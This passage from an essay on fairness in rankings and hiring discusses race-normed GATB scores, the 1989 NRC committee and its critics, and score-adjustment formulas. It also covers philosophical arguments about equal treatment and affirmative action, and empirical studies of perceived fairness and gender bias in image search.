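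For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a percentile score of 70, so they had the same rank for referral. Employers got the percentiles without the conversion tables, and applicants never learned that the comparison groups differed. The Justice Department considered the practice reverse discrimination and threatened to sue. In 1986 the two departments agreed not to extend it until a scientific committee had reviewed it.

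*Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report by a National Research Council committee, distinguishes two ideas of a fair test. By the first, people with the same score should do equally well in the job. By the second, people who do equally well in the job should have the same chance of being selected. The committee illustrates the conflict using the test scores and supervisors' ratings of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters.

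| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Those who passed but were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Those who failed but were good workers | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

The first two rows suggest that the test is unfair to Black carpenters, and the last two suggest that it is unfair to white carpenters, although all four rows come from the same 136 people. The test can satisfy both ideas of fairness only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same pattern of scores and performance.

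The committee did not think that the test was biased against Black applicants, since if anything it slightly overestimated how well they would do. But the test predicted poorly for everyone, with a correlation of about 0.3 between scores and supervisors' ratings, so many low scorers of every race would have done well in the job. A group with more low scorers therefore has more good workers who are rejected because of their scores. The committee concluded that the weaknesses of a test should not do the most harm to groups already burdened by discrimination, and it recommended that the service continue to adjust scores.

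The committee also estimated how much within-group scoring would reduce the test's predictive accuracy. If the service referred 20 percent of majority applicants, it would refer only 4 percent of minority applicants by raw score, but 20 percent by within-group score. Using within-group scores would lower the correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 on less favourable assumptions about how well the test predicts performance for Black workers. The committee considered the loss slight but noted that it grows when employers can choose from 10 or 20 candidates for each post.

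A second version of the adjustment depends on how good the test is. It adds

(1 − r²) × m

to each minority score, where r is now the correlation between scores and job performance, and m is the difference between the groups' averages. With r = 0.3, it adds 91 percent of the difference. With a perfect test it adds nothing. For the eight applicants m is 0.14, and a test as weak as the GATB would again put u3 first and u5 last. u6 would rank above u5 unless r was higher than 0.96, which is far beyond any hiring test.

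The committee also found signs of disparate uncertainty. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, another chapter of the National Academies report, covers 72 studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. The average correlation between scores and ratings was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. However, the typical error of prediction was larger for Black workers in only 40 of the 72 studies, so the difference in uncertainty may have been small.

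To avoid taking referrals away from anyone, the committee suggested that the service study a combined rule, which would refer everyone who qualified by either raw or within-group score. If the employer interviewed four of the eight applicants, u1 to u4 would qualify by raw score, and u6 would be added as a fifth by within-group score. This helps only if the employer will interview more people. In a ranking, total exposure is fixed, so any attention the fifth person gets comes from the others. The committee conceded that majority applicants could complain of diluted chances.

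Gottfredson accepts much of the committee's arithmetic but rejects its conclusion. She argues that the committee gave no technical reason for preferring the first two rows of the table to the last two, and so presented a political choice as a scientific finding. She says the committee's standard would make every imperfect but unbiased test unfair whenever groups differ in average score. She also argues that sorting people into good and poor workers hides differences within each category, since the good white workers tended to be better than the good Black workers.

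She also points out that the adjustment helps the wrong people. It is defended as a way to help capable workers with low scores, but every member of the group gets the bonus, and the highest scorers among them are referred first. In her simulation of the carpenters, six more good Black workers and twelve more poor ones passed with adjusted scores. The share of poor workers among the Black carpenters who passed rose from 38 to 55 percent.

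That simulation rests on 45 people and an assumed correlation, so the exact figures mean little, but lowering a pass mark generally lets in more of both kinds. Her charge that the committee made a value judgement is also fair. She considers both pairs of rows flawed and thinks that such judgements should be made openly, by stating how much each kind of error matters. Always choosing the higher scorer, which she defends against banding, is also a value judgement, since it puts productivity ahead of a good worker's risk of rejection. Both sides rely on supervisors' ratings, which the committee warned might be biased. If they were, the count of 16 "good" Black carpenters may have been too low.

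### Between raw and within-group scores

Congress banned score adjustments by race, sex and ethnicity in 1991, but computer scientists have since returned to the idea. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, in *Matching Code and Law* (2020), let the user choose any point between raw scores and a common scale on which all groups have the same distribution:

adjusted score = (1 − θ) × raw score + θ × score on the common scale.

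At θ = 0 the scores stay the same, and at θ = 1 they depend only on each person's rank within their own group. The common scale is a compromise between the groups' score distributions, chosen to change scores as little as possible overall. With four men and four women, it gives the highest-scoring man and woman the average of their two scores, and it averages each lower-ranked pair in the same way. u1 and u3 both get 0.93, u2 and u6 get 0.825, u4 and u7 get 0.725, and u5 and u8 get 0.675. The order within each gender stays the same at every θ.

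| θ | Ranking | Women's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.06 | u1, u2, u3, u4, u5, u6, u7, u8 | 38.1% |
| 0.07 to 0.27 | u1, u2, u3, u4, u6, u5, u7, u8 | 38.8% |
| 0.28 to 0.47 | u1, u3, u2, u4, u6, u5, u7, u8 | 42.2% |
| 0.48 to 0.64 | u1, u3, u2, u6, u4, u5, u7, u8 | 43.3% |
| 0.65 to 0.99 | u1, u3, u2, u6, u4, u7, u5, u8 | 43.8% |
| 1, with coin tosses for ties | four tied pairs | 50.0% |

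A very small adjustment puts u6 above u5, but moving her above u4 takes about half of the full adjustment. Even at θ = 0.99, women have well under half of the exposure because u1 still ranks just ahead of u3.

The formula doesn't determine what θ should be. An employer who believes that the groups are equally able and that the whole difference in scores is error has a reason to choose 1, and one who trusts the scores completely has a reason to choose 0. The committee's formula supports a value in between, based on how badly the test predicts. At the GATB's correlation of 0.3, it closes 91 percent of the gap between the groups' averages even if the scores are not biased.

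## The argument for equal treatment

Even accurate scores don't show why a small difference in score should bring only a small difference in attention. That takes a moral argument, which runs as follows:

1. A high place in a ranking is a good for the person who holds it.
2. A person's score measures the strength of their claim to that good.
3. People with equal claims should get equal amounts of the good, and people with nearly equal claims should get nearly equal amounts.
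4. Belonging to a group, such as men or women, makes nobody's claim stronger or weaker.
5. So people with similar scores should get similar exposure, whatever their group.

The conclusion counts against both the employer's quota, which puts u6 three places above u5, and ranking by score, which gives 0.37 more exposure to u1 than to u2. Anyone who uses the argument to reject quotas therefore has to give up strict score order too. Few people would deny the premise that a high place is a good, at least on a list of people to hire, but the other premises are more controversial.

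### Equal claims and lotteries

Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones, and concludes that shares should match merit. He argues in the *Politics* that the best flutes should go to the best players, not to people of better birth. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) links Dwork and colleagues' similarity condition to this tradition of treating like cases alike.

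The philosopher John Broome gave the principle a more exact form in "Fairness" (1990). He counts a reason for giving someone a good as a claim only if it is a duty owed to that person. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, among other sources. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that fairness, in Broome's account, is purely a matter of comparison. If people with equal claims all get the same amount, the outcome is perfectly fair, even if they all get nothing. Broome treats the duty to satisfy claims as a separate requirement. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that definitions of fairness should be based on comparisons, and that any unfairness to individuals should leave finite evidence. Here, u2 can supply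 such evidence by pointing to u1.

When a good can't be divided, Broome recommends a lottery in which each person's chance reflects the strength of their claim, a proposal that Sharadin (2016) discusses in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. According to Piller, a lottery is only second best. It gives two people with equal claims equal chances, but after the draw one has the good and the other has nothing. Withholding the good from both would be fairer, though usually wasteful.

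Suppose the employer fills a single job by such a lottery and treats each person's score as the strength of their claim. If only u5 and u6 were competing, their chances would be 50.3 and 49.7 percent. With all eight in the draw, u1 would have a 15 percent chance and u8 a 10 percent chance. The expected score of the person hired would be 0.81, compared with 0.97 if the employer chose u1 directly.

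Few employers would accept this, and Broome's theory doesn't require them to, because other considerations can outweigh fairness. Piller gives the example of a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, all with equally strong claims. Treating nobody would be perfectly fair, but the doctor should still treat someone. The argument therefore gives an employer a reason to treat similar scores similarly, but a large enough loss elsewhere can override that reason.

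Attention is easier to share than a job because it can be divided almost perfectly over thousands of searches. Equity of attention then applies Broome's formula with scores in place of claims, dividing attention in proportion to scores. Sharing attention between items with similar scores also makes the results only slightly less useful to the reader.

### Whether a score measures a claim

An employer usually prefers u1 because he would do the job better, which benefits the employer and its customers. By Broome's definition, this gives u1 a claim only if the employer also has a duty to him.

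Desert might explain such a duty. David Miller argues in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) that the best-qualified candidate deserves the job. A job brings pay and standing, and the person who will do it best is most likely to deserve them. But this argument supports ranking by score more than it supports giving similar scores similar exposure. If u1 is certain to do the job best, only he deserves it, however small the gap between his score and u2's. To defend u2's complaint, one has to add that the scores are uncertain, or that attention is itself a reward that people deserve in proportion to merit.

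What people deserve may also depend on how they got their scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* recounts an argument by James Rachels (1978) that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they never faced the obstacles that Black applicants did. A score can therefore predict performance accurately and still overstate what a person deserves.

The argument also leaves unclear what applicants have a claim to. Piller raises this problem for scarce medical treatment. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, young patients have stronger claims than old ones, but if they only have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. Similarly, if applicants have a claim to the job, a higher score may strengthen it. But if they only have a claim to a proper reading of their application, all eight have the same claim, and the employer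 should read every application with equal care or shuffle the list. The argument depends on something in between, a claim to exposure that grows with the score.

Ronald Dworkin denied that anyone has a right to be judged by one fixed standard of merit. In "Bakke's Case: Are Quotas Unfair?" (1977), which defended race-conscious admission to medical school, he argued that quick hands count as merit in a surgeon only because they help the surgeon serve patients. He thought being Black would count as merit in the same sense if it helped a doctor do some medical job better. Elsewhere he distinguished equal treatment, which means getting the same share of something, from treatment as an equal, which means getting the same concern and respect. He thought everyone has a right to treatment as an equal, but a right to equal shares only in special cases.

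A defender of equal treatment can let the employer choose the standard, as long as the employer applies it to everyone. This protects u5 from an employer who advertises one standard and ranks by another, which would also be unfair to anyone who had trained to meet the advertised standard. u5 has less protection if the employer announces in advance, for good reasons connected with the work, that being a woman counts towards the score. u6 might then have the stronger claim under that standard. Whether group membership can alter a claim therefore depends partly on the purpose of the job.

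### The emptiness objection

Peter Westen made a more general objection in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982). Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so nobody can treat like cases alike without first deciding which likenesses matter. Once we have a rule for what each kind of person should get, we can follow it, and the principle of equality adds nothing. Aristotle had already noticed part of the difficulty when he wrote that everyone wants shares to match merit, but that democrats identify merit with free birth, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with virtue.

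In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) makes a similar objection to the similarity condition. He imagines two universities that train admissions software on their own past decisions. At one, the software learns to prefer white applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism holds Black students back at the university and afterwards. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and for unequal access to preparation. Its software learns to treat a white applicant with 1400 points and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar.

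Both systems can satisfy the condition with a suitable choice of distance d. Fleisher thinks only the first university is clearly treating people unfairly, but he needs a separate moral judgment to conclude this. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that individual fairness can be manipulated when a model predicts scores, and argues that it is a very weak requirement for some choices of distance.

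For groups that are hard to compare, Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking each group separately and treating people at the same level in their own groups as alike. Among the eight applicants, u2 would then count as similar to u6, and u5 as similar to u8. If each such pair received equal exposure, women as a group would receive as much as men. Under this definition of similarity, treating similar people similarly would therefore require parity between the groups.

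One reply is that equality does add something when there isn't enough for everyone, as is the case in every ranking. Suppose u1 and u2 both qualify for first place under the employer's rule, and only one can have it. The rule doesn't settle who should get it, but Broome's principle requires the employer to give them equal chances.

Fleisher himself thinks a promising reply is that d can usefully summarise moral judgments people have already made. An employer who fixed d in advance could then use the condition to find decisions that conflicted with those judgments. But this doesn't show that the judgments are right. The argument for equal treatment uses difference in score as its d, so it still needs a defence of the premises about scores and groups.

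### Fleisher's other objections

Fleisher also argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. A program that advises a university to reject everyone meets this condition, but capable applicants could rightly complain of unfairness. Broome's theory implies that rejecting everyone is fair but still wrong, because it satisfies nobody's claim. Fleisher rejects this kind of reply, partly because on many accounts fairness requires an adequate justification for how each person fares. The disagreement matters less for rankings than for admissions, because reordering a list can't make everyone worse off.

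Fleisher also objects to methods that learn the similarity metric d by asking people who is similar to whom. With enough judges, random errors cancel out, but a prejudice that most of them share does not. He recommends using measures of group fairness as well, since they can reveal biases that appear only in the overall pattern.

His remaining objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire have the same grades, and both scored 1300 on the test. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee could reasonably remain undecided, even though her application has improved.

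Fleisher infers that no numerical distance can describe the case. If the committee's indecision means that Bridget and Claire are equally far from an ideal applicant both before and after Claire's retake, then Claire's distance can't have changed. But it must have shrunk, because her application improved.

The inference depends on treating indecision as equality. The committee may instead have only a rough idea of how far each applicant is from the ideal, and 20 points may be too few to matter. Neither applicant would then have a clearly stronger claim, and giving them about the same chance would still be reasonable. Fleisher exempts group fairness from this objection because its measures only require knowing who belongs to which group. But most of the ranking quotas described above are not exempt, since an employer still has to rank the women against each other, which requires a common scale.

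Fleisher also cites an objection by Johnson and Jordan that the principle of treating like cases alike, when stated as a distance, forbids sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age, which separates people born a day apart. Defenders of the cut-off can answer that a fixed age is easy to apply and hard to abuse, and that this outweighs the unfairness at the boundary. An employer could defend ranking candidates by score in the same way, but the defence is weaker where software can rotate candidates with close scores with almost no effort.

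### Preference between equals

The premise about groups is easiest to test on candidates who are otherwise equal. If u6 had also scored 0.73, the argument would imply that the employer should toss a coin for fifth place. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in "Preferential Hiring" (1973) that choosing the woman can be right. She limited her defence to university jobs and equally qualified candidates, though she suggested that it might extend to unequally qualified ones.

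Thomson accepted that applicants have a right to equal consideration, but she thought a debt could override it. The community had wronged women and Black people by excluding them, and it owed them amends. She thought it not entirely inappropriate for white men to bear the burden. Few of them had done the wrong themselves, but they had benefited from it, at least through the confidence of knowing that others recognised them as full members of the community.

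In Broome's terms, such a debt could be a further source of claims. If u6 has a claim to amends as well as one based on her score, her total claim is stronger than u5's, and a coin toss would treat unequal claims as equal. Thomson's case is therefore compatible with treating equal claims equally, but it conflicts with the premise that the score alone measures a claim. If group membership is enough to establish the debt, it also conflicts with the premise about groups.

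Robert Simon replied in 1974 that the amends would go to the wrong people, and that the wrong people would bear the burden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his objection and similar ones, applicants with good credentials are the members of their group least likely to have been harmed by past wrongs, and the young white men who lose out are the least likely to be responsible for them. Limiting preference to equally qualified candidates makes the first problem worse, because it does nothing for a woman whom discrimination kept from qualifying.

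This is a good objection to treating group membership as proof of a debt. u6 may still have a claim to amends, but the employer would have to look at u6's own history to find out. In defence of preference, Mary Anne Warren (1977) argued that men who lose a job through it have probably gained from discrimination at other times, and that women who benefit have probably suffered from discrimination. That might justify a rule for people the employer knows nothing else about, but a man who never gained from discrimination would still have a complaint.

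Alan Goldman argued in 1979 that hiring the most competent person is part of a right to equal opportunity. But he accepted temporary departures from this rule where opportunities were unjustly unequal elsewhere, if the departures would make them more equal.

How much a ranking changes when one group is preferred among equals depends on who counts as equal. Justice Everywhere, a blog by philosophers, proposes favouring members of marginalised groups among people who are equally competent as far as anyone can tell, and argues that this should not compromise competence. If only u5 and u6 count as tied, such a rule just swaps them, but if ties are as wide as the sliding score band, it puts u5 last.

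A lottery between close candidates has a practical advantage over a preference for either gender, because outsiders can check it more easily. They can rarely check whether two candidates were really tied, so they may suspect discrimination when an employer breaks ties by gender.

### What people judge to be fair

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 people in the United States about a lender with $50,000 and two applicants who each wanted all of it. Each participant saw one pair of repayment rates for the applicants, either 55 and 50 percent, 70 and 40, 90 and 10, or 100 and 20. Participants rated the fairness of three decisions from 1 to 9: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, and dividing it in proportion to the rates.

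Participants rated the proportional division as fairer than the equal split for every pair. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55 and 50 or 70 and 40, but the difference was not significant for the two wider gaps. At 55 and 50, they thought an equal split was fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. These answers support proportionality and suggest that people object to treating nearly equal applicants very differently.

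In a second experiment, another 1,800 people also learned that one applicant was Black and the other white. The proportional division again had the most support, but race affected the other ratings. For the two widest gaps, participants rated giving everything to the better applicant above an equal split only when that applicant was Black. Many of them therefore seem to have treated race as relevant, contrary to the premise about groups.

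A ranking has fixed places, so it cannot divide benefits as freely as a lender can divide money. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 6, the fairness of rankings of eight students. The students were ranked for scholarships that fell from $8,000 for first place to $1,000 for eighth. The study had 12 versions with 40 participants each, which varied the sizes of the two groups of students, the spread of grades, and whether the groups were Black and white or purple and yellow.

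Respondents strongly preferred grade order, even when it put all four members of one group above all four members of the other. With equal group sizes, they judged re-ranked lists less harshly when grades ran from 90 to 100 than when they ran from 60 to 100. Race also affected ratings in some versions. When grades were widely spread and grade order put six Black students above two white ones, 92 percent rated it in the upper half of the scale, compared with 70 percent when the races were reversed.

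The two studies support different versions of individual fairness. In one set of lists, grades ran from 99 down to 92. Dividing the $36,000 in awards in proportion to grades would have given the top student about $4,665 and the bottom student about $4,335, but participants approved of an order that gave these students $8,000 and $1,000. However, participants could not divide the money differently or rotate the places, and the instructions described the awards as merit scholarships, which may have encouraged them to go by grades.

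Newer studies use different methods. *Exploring "Just Noticeable" Group Fairness in Rankings* (Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) used forced choices between two options, because people may interpret the points on a rating scale differently. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (Burda and van Otterloo, 2026) expressed the principles behind common fairness measures as statements that people could accept or reject, then used example data to show that the measures people favour can conflict.

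*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) warns that it is unclear whether non-experts understand formal definitions of fairness well enough to criticise them. Showing people concrete divisions or lists, as the loan and scholarship studies did, partly avoids this problem, but then the answers concern those outcomes and not the general rules behind them. Both studies also recruited only in the United States, and *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) argues that researchers need to compare countries.

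Such studies can help an employer predict which rankings people will accept or resent. They are also evidence against the claim that common sense always favours the higher scorer, since the loan study found the opposite for applicants who were nearly equal. But they can't establish that a rule is fair, because a large sample reduces random error but not shared prejudice. The effects of race in both studies might reflect prejudice or a considered view about past injustice, and the ratings alone don't show which.

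## The argument for proportional visibility

Equal percentages are hard to defend for their own sake. McGowan and Brest (1995), in *Affirmative Action for Whom*, knew of no plausible political or social theory that makes proportional representation an ultimate objective. So an employer who raises women's share of exposure from 38.1 percent to 50 percent needs a further reason. That reason might be that past injustice has lowered the women's scores, that workplaces should be integrated, that no group should stay at the bottom of society, or that readers form beliefs about a group from the people they see in the ranking. Each reason leads to a different quota.

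| Reason | Share a group is due | Reference population | When the quota ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | What it would have had without the injustice | People who would have qualified without it | When scores no longer carry its effects |
| Integration | Enough members to be more than tokens | The workforce and the society around it | When the group is no longer segregated |
| Anti-subordination | Enough to stop rankings from holding a low-status group down | Society as a whole | When the group's status is no longer low |
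| Viewers' beliefs | What gives viewers a true picture | People in the occupation | Never, but the share changes with the occupation |

### Correcting past injustice

The corrective argument has four premises:

1. Injustice has lowered the scores of a group's members.
2. Ranking by those scores passes the disadvantage on.
3. An employer who can avoid passing on an injustice ought to do so, even if somebody else committed it.
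4. Group membership is a good enough guide to who suffered it.

The first two premises are about causes and the third is about duty. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* draws the same line between two meanings of "responsibility" for accumulated disadvantage. Someone can agree that bad schools lowered an applicant's score and still deny that the employer has to make up for it. *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* describes a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court did put that duty on employers, barring them from using certain tests and educational requirements that put Black applicants at a disadvantage because their schooling had been inferior. The article also observes that letting one person vote doesn't take the vote from anyone else. In a ranking, however, the correction always reduces another applicant's exposure.

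The scores can be accurate predictions, unlike those in the statistical models of biased scores. A woman whose parents paid only for her brothers' education may really be less good at the job now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a company that used to confine Black workers to its maintenance department. After ending that practice, the company still made anyone who changed departments give up their seniority. The rule did not mention race, but it kept older Black workers in maintenance. A hiring score that counts seniority would have the same effect. Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that treating similar people similarly can preserve inequality when the measure of similarity reflects past bias.

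The right quota depends on how much the injustice lowered women's scores, so half of the exposure would be the right share only by coincidence. If it lowered each of the four women's scores by 0.05, adding that back gives the order u1, u3, u2, u4, u6, u5, u7, u8, and women get 42.2 percent of the exposure. If it lowered each score by 0.085, u3 comes first and women get 51.5 percent.

Robert Simon's objection, that amends go to the wrong people, applies to such quotas too. According to the encyclopedia, a White House review of affirmative action in the 1990s kept running into the question of why a college should prefer the Black son of a successful neurosurgeon to the white son of an Appalachian coal miner. The eight applicants raise a similar problem. The employer's prefix quota moves u6 and u7 up, and the lottery for equal average exposure mostly helps u3. Neither helps u8, the woman whose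 score needs the most correction if a low score is a sign of injury.

Charles Lawrence and Mari Matsuda reply that white people have an advantage whatever their class, so the neurosurgeon's son is owed something too. Elizabeth Anderson's *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny* (2002) offers a more careful defence, although she does not rest her own case on it. It assumes that nearly every member of a group has suffered discrimination, that no available remedy fully makes up for it, and that proving each injury separately would cost so much that most victims would get nothing. Under those conditions, refusing a remedy for the whole group would be a greater injustice than giving a few people something they weren't owed.

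That is a good reason not to exclude u3, but it doesn't explain why u8 should get nothing. Correction is therefore a better argument for adjusting for known obstacles, such as a poor school, than for a gender quota. It is also an argument for helping people before anyone ranks them.

### Integrating workplaces

Anderson herself thinks compensation is the wrong model. Employers who practise affirmative action may never have discriminated, and the people they hire may never have suffered discrimination. She defends the practice as a way to end segregation. Her subject is Black Americans, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

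1. Black Americans live, study and work largely apart from white Americans, which cuts them off from opportunities even where nobody discriminates.
2. A democracy needs citizens, and especially leaders, who know one another's circumstances from dealing with one another as equals.
3. Anyone who can reduce segregation has a reason to do so, whether or not they caused it.
4. Hiring more than a token number of Black workers reduces it.

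Much of the support for the first premise comes from how people find jobs. Anderson cites research from the 1990s in which at least 60 percent of employers frequently advertised openings through informal networks, typically by word of mouth through current staff. In major metropolitan areas where minorities lived, 58 percent of white-owned firms had no minority employees. When such a firm turns down a Black applicant, her neighbours also lose someone who could have told them about the next vacancy or recommended them for it. A white applicant's neighbours usually have other contacts, so they lose less when she is turned down.

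Anderson relies on the contact hypothesis for the fourth premise in *Racial Integration as a Compelling Interest* (2004). The hypothesis is that prejudice declines when people of equal standing work together towards a shared goal with their institution's support, because they then have a reason to find out what their colleagues are actually like. A single newcomer has less effect than several. There is more evidence of this for women than for racial minorities, which helps in applying the argument to gender. But women and men mostly grow up in the same homes and neighbourhoods, so for them the argument covers little beyond segregated occupations.

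The integration argument does not support an exact percentage. It depends on who already works at the firm, not who applied. It gives a reason to rank u6 above u5 if u6 would be one of two women among 40 men, but not if half of the employer's staff are already women. Anderson would also give stronger preference to more segregated groups. She defends a law school that gave more weight to admitting African Americans than Hispanic applicants, because African Americans were the more segregated group.

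The complaint about the neurosurgeon's son has less force against the integration argument. Anderson regards the people who benefit as partners in breaking down barriers, not as victims, so it makes sense to choose those most likely to succeed. They can pass on job leads and know-how to people with fewer contacts. She points out that most middle-class Black people were the first generation of their families to get there and still had much poorer relatives and friends. The same reasoning limits the preference, because people who can't do the job can't change anyone's mind about their group. She therefore allows employers to compromise valid standards of merit only at the margins.

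The encyclopedia adds a premise the argument needs: the drawbacks of integration must not be too great. Richard Sander argued in 2004 that admissions policies at American law schools placed Black students at schools where they struggled. Close to half of them finished in the bottom tenth of their class, and he estimated that admissions without regard to race would produce more Black lawyers. Other researchers disputed his methods. William Bowen and Derek Bok had found in 1998 that, among the selective colleges they studied, students with similar credentials were more likely to graduate from the better ones. Universities release too little data to settle the dispute. Sander's concern applies more to quotas that reach far down a list than to one that moves u6 past people who scored only 0.01 and 0.09 more than she did.

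Another objection is that quotas mark people by group. Terry Eastland and William Bennett wrote in 1979 that counting by race can't lead to a society in which race doesn't matter. Ronald Dworkin treated this as a question of strategy, arguing in The New York Review of Books that having more Black professionals would eventually make Black Americans less conscious of race, and that admissions could then ignore race. Anderson similarly expects workers to pay less attention to a colleague's group once that group has more than a few members in the workplace.

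Whether preferences harm the people they favour may depend on what those people are told. The Nation's *And Justice for All* reports that women and minority students and employees tend to doubt themselves more and do worse when told they took the place of someone better qualified than when told they belong.

The mark can also affect what a reader infers from a ranking. A recruiter who knows that the software moves women up can guess that the woman in fourth place scored less than the man in fifth, and may discount her. The recruiter may then discount u3 as well, even though she is third on score alone. Anderson answers that everyone must meet the same standard once they are in the job. But a woman has to be hired before she can meet that standard and show that the discount was wrong.

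### Groups kept at the bottom

Driver (2024) explains that segregated schools treated pupils differently by race and also suggested that Black people were inferior. People who think segregation was wrong because of the different treatment have a reason to oppose every racial quota, but those who think it was wrong because of the message of inferiority can accept a quota that raises the standing of a group others look down on.

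Owen Fiss, an American legal scholar, developed the second view in "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause" (1976). He thought that some groups exist apart from their particular members, and that each member's standing depends partly on the group's. He was mainly concerned with groups that had long been at the bottom of society and had little political power. According to *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, his principle would have courts strike down laws that harm the status of a disadvantaged group. A contributor to Boston Review agrees with Fiss that subjugating a group is as forbidden as classifying individuals unfairly.

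This applies to rankings only if low places help to keep a group's status low. That is implausible for one employer's list of eight but more plausible for software that ranks applicants for thousands of employers, because a group that does badly on one of its lists will then do badly on most of them.

A quota justified by anti-subordination protects only groups with low status. Suppose men make up a fifth of the applicants for nursing jobs and seldom reach the top of the list. Under proportional representation, they have a claim to a fifth of the top places. Under anti-subordination, they have no claim, because men as a group don't have low status. Under the corrective argument, they have a claim only if injustice lowered their scores.

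This one-sidedness matters when a minority scores highly. An exact share is a maximum as well as a minimum, and the theorem on caps showed how far a maximum can push such a minority down. Universities have deliberately sought this result. Anderson recalls that Columbia University once adopted intelligence tests because they would reduce the number of Jewish students it admitted. A defender of anti-subordination can condemn both that policy and an exact quota with the same effect, and can set a minimum for low-status groups without a maximum for any minority. Correction and integration don't require a maximum either. But a minimum still displaces people, and some of them may belong to the high-scoring minority if it competes for the remaining places.

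Critics have asked which groups Fiss's principle would protect. A second contributor to Boston Review says they cite the elderly, disabled people, gay people and the poor, and warns against confusing disadvantage with caste. An employer therefore can't use the principle alone to decide which groups to protect. The employer also needs evidence about each group's status, and reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases.

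The groups on any list are also coarse, and they overlap. Binns notes that separate checks on gender and race can both miss unfairness to Black women. Suppose u4, u5, u7 and u8 are Black and the other four applicants are white. In score order, u4 is the only Black applicant in the first four places. The prefix quota for women replaces him with u6, so all four are white. If the employer also set a quota of two Black applicants in the first four places, u3, u6, u4 and u5 would satisfy both quotas without including a Black woman.

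Quotas for every combination of characteristics would prevent this, but ten characteristics with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of candidates on most shortlists. Binns adds that fairness checks on so many small groups can end up fitting chance patterns in the data.

Defenders can reply that if employers and neighbours sort people by race, then race is the category that matters, however crude. Anderson makes this point about integration, where she considers race directly relevant and not a stand-in for poverty or bad schooling. The reply gives less support to using such categories for correction, since people of the same race or gender have had very different lives.

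### What viewers come to believe

The remaining argument does not depend on how the ranked people have fared. It has three premises:

1. People infer who does a job, and who could do it, from the people they see near the top of a list.
2. If a list shows too few members of a group, its viewers come away with false beliefs.
3. Whoever controls the order should avoid misleading viewers when this costs little.

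None of these premises is about what the people on the list deserve. An image search for "engineer" can give the searcher a false idea of engineering even if the people pictured are models who gain nothing from appearing first.

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) tested the first premise in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with US employment figures. Women were 11 percent of the people shown for "CEO", for example, but 27 percent of American chief executives. In an experiment, participants estimated the share of women in an occupation. Two weeks later, they saw image results with an altered gender balance and estimated again. The images accounted for about 7 percent of the second estimate, a small effect compared with that of people's existing beliefs.

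People should be easier to influence when they have not yet formed an opinion. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms*, showed nearly 400 Americans image results for unfamiliar occupations such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). In one version about 90 percent of the people shown were men, and in the other the genders were balanced. Participants who saw the balanced version were less inclined to think of the typical worker as a man and favoured men less when choosing whom to hire.

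Guilbeault and colleagues (2024), in *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias*, had 450 Americans look up occupations on Google, some searching for images and others for written descriptions. Those who saw images had more strongly gendered beliefs afterwards, and a difference was still measurable three days later. The experiment compared images with text and did not test different rankings, so it supports re-ranking images less directly than it supports the claim that images shape beliefs.

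Language models reproduce some of the same distortions. In *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that online images show women as younger than men in the same occupations. When they had ChatGPT write CVs, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and when it rated CVs, it gave older men higher ratings. Skewed images can therefore matter even if no person looks at them, because they may help train software that later scores applicants.

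If the aim is to show an occupation accurately, a group's quota should match its share of the workers. When 20 percent of workers are women, a first page that is half women would lead viewers to overestimate women's share. Because a group can be over-represented in this way, this argument supports a maximum, unlike the one from anti-subordination. Some people want to show more women than their share of the occupation, to encourage girls who might enter the field. They need the further premise that viewers' beliefs about who could do the job matter more than their beliefs about who does it now.

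The argument is weaker for job applicants than for images. A recruiter reads the order of a shortlist as information about suitability. If u6 is ranked above u4, the recruiter will probably conclude, wrongly, that she scored higher than he did. The employer could avoid this by labelling the list as adjusted, but that would encourage the discounting described above. Showing the applicants with their scores, in no particular order, would not mislead anyone.

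### Whether visibility changes who gets chosen

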